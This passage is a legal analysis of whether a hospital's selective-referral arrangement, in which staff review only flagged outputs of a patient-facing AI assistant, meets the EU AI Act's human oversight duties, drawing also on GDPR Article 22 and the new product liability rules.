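The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

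- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the systems and keep the automatic logs they control, normally for at least six months.

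These requirements don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, that will cover human oversight.

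For health care, the main rule concerns medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke lists AI safety components in medical devices among the systems to which the August 2028 date applies. Whether the hospital's assistant counts as a device depends largely on its intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to help diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, while a chatbot that only gives visiting hours is not.

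Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily exempt a system from these duties. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human oversight alone isn't enough for a provider to remove an Annex III system from the high-risk class.

### Whether selective referral could comply

Article 14 gives some support to selective referral. For remote biometric identification, it requires at least two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. It has no such rule for other high-risk systems, which suggests that lawmakers didn't intend people to approve every output.

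Several legal interpretations support oversight by referral. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring a person who can override the system, but not one who is always present. Baum and colleagues argue that uncertainty thresholds and hand-offs can support the powers to override and interrupt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* goes further and reads Article 14 as requiring the type of oversight to fit each case, which is roughly what a referral system attempts. But it concludes that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents as they run can match oversight to each case.

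The hospital would have difficulty meeting a stricter reading. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist question on whether a human remains in control of individual decision-making processes. The hospital would have trouble answering yes for the 8,600 unflagged prompts, because each answer reaches the patient before any member of staff sees it. At a minimum, staff would need a way to find, correct and withdraw those answers, and to stop the service if the audit revealed a serious problem.

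Data protection law could be stricter still. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux point out that many people read it as requiring a person in the decision process. If the assistant also decided which patients got an appointment, its unflagged decisions might fall under that article.

Good records would help the hospital's case but not settle it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that records can be evidence of oversight without fulfilling the duty to oversee, and that a bare log may not even show that effective oversight was possible. The hospital should therefore record the competing readings, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it, and the audit results, as well as the scores.

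The Commission has not yet answered the question. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will follow. Under the current text, a detector with no other safeguards would be hard to defend, because nobody would measure its misses or be able to correct them. The combined arrangement would be easier to defend, provided that reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the assistant.

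Courts may examine such arrangements before Article 14 applies. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, these include duties to disclose evidence. In some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts will also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise.
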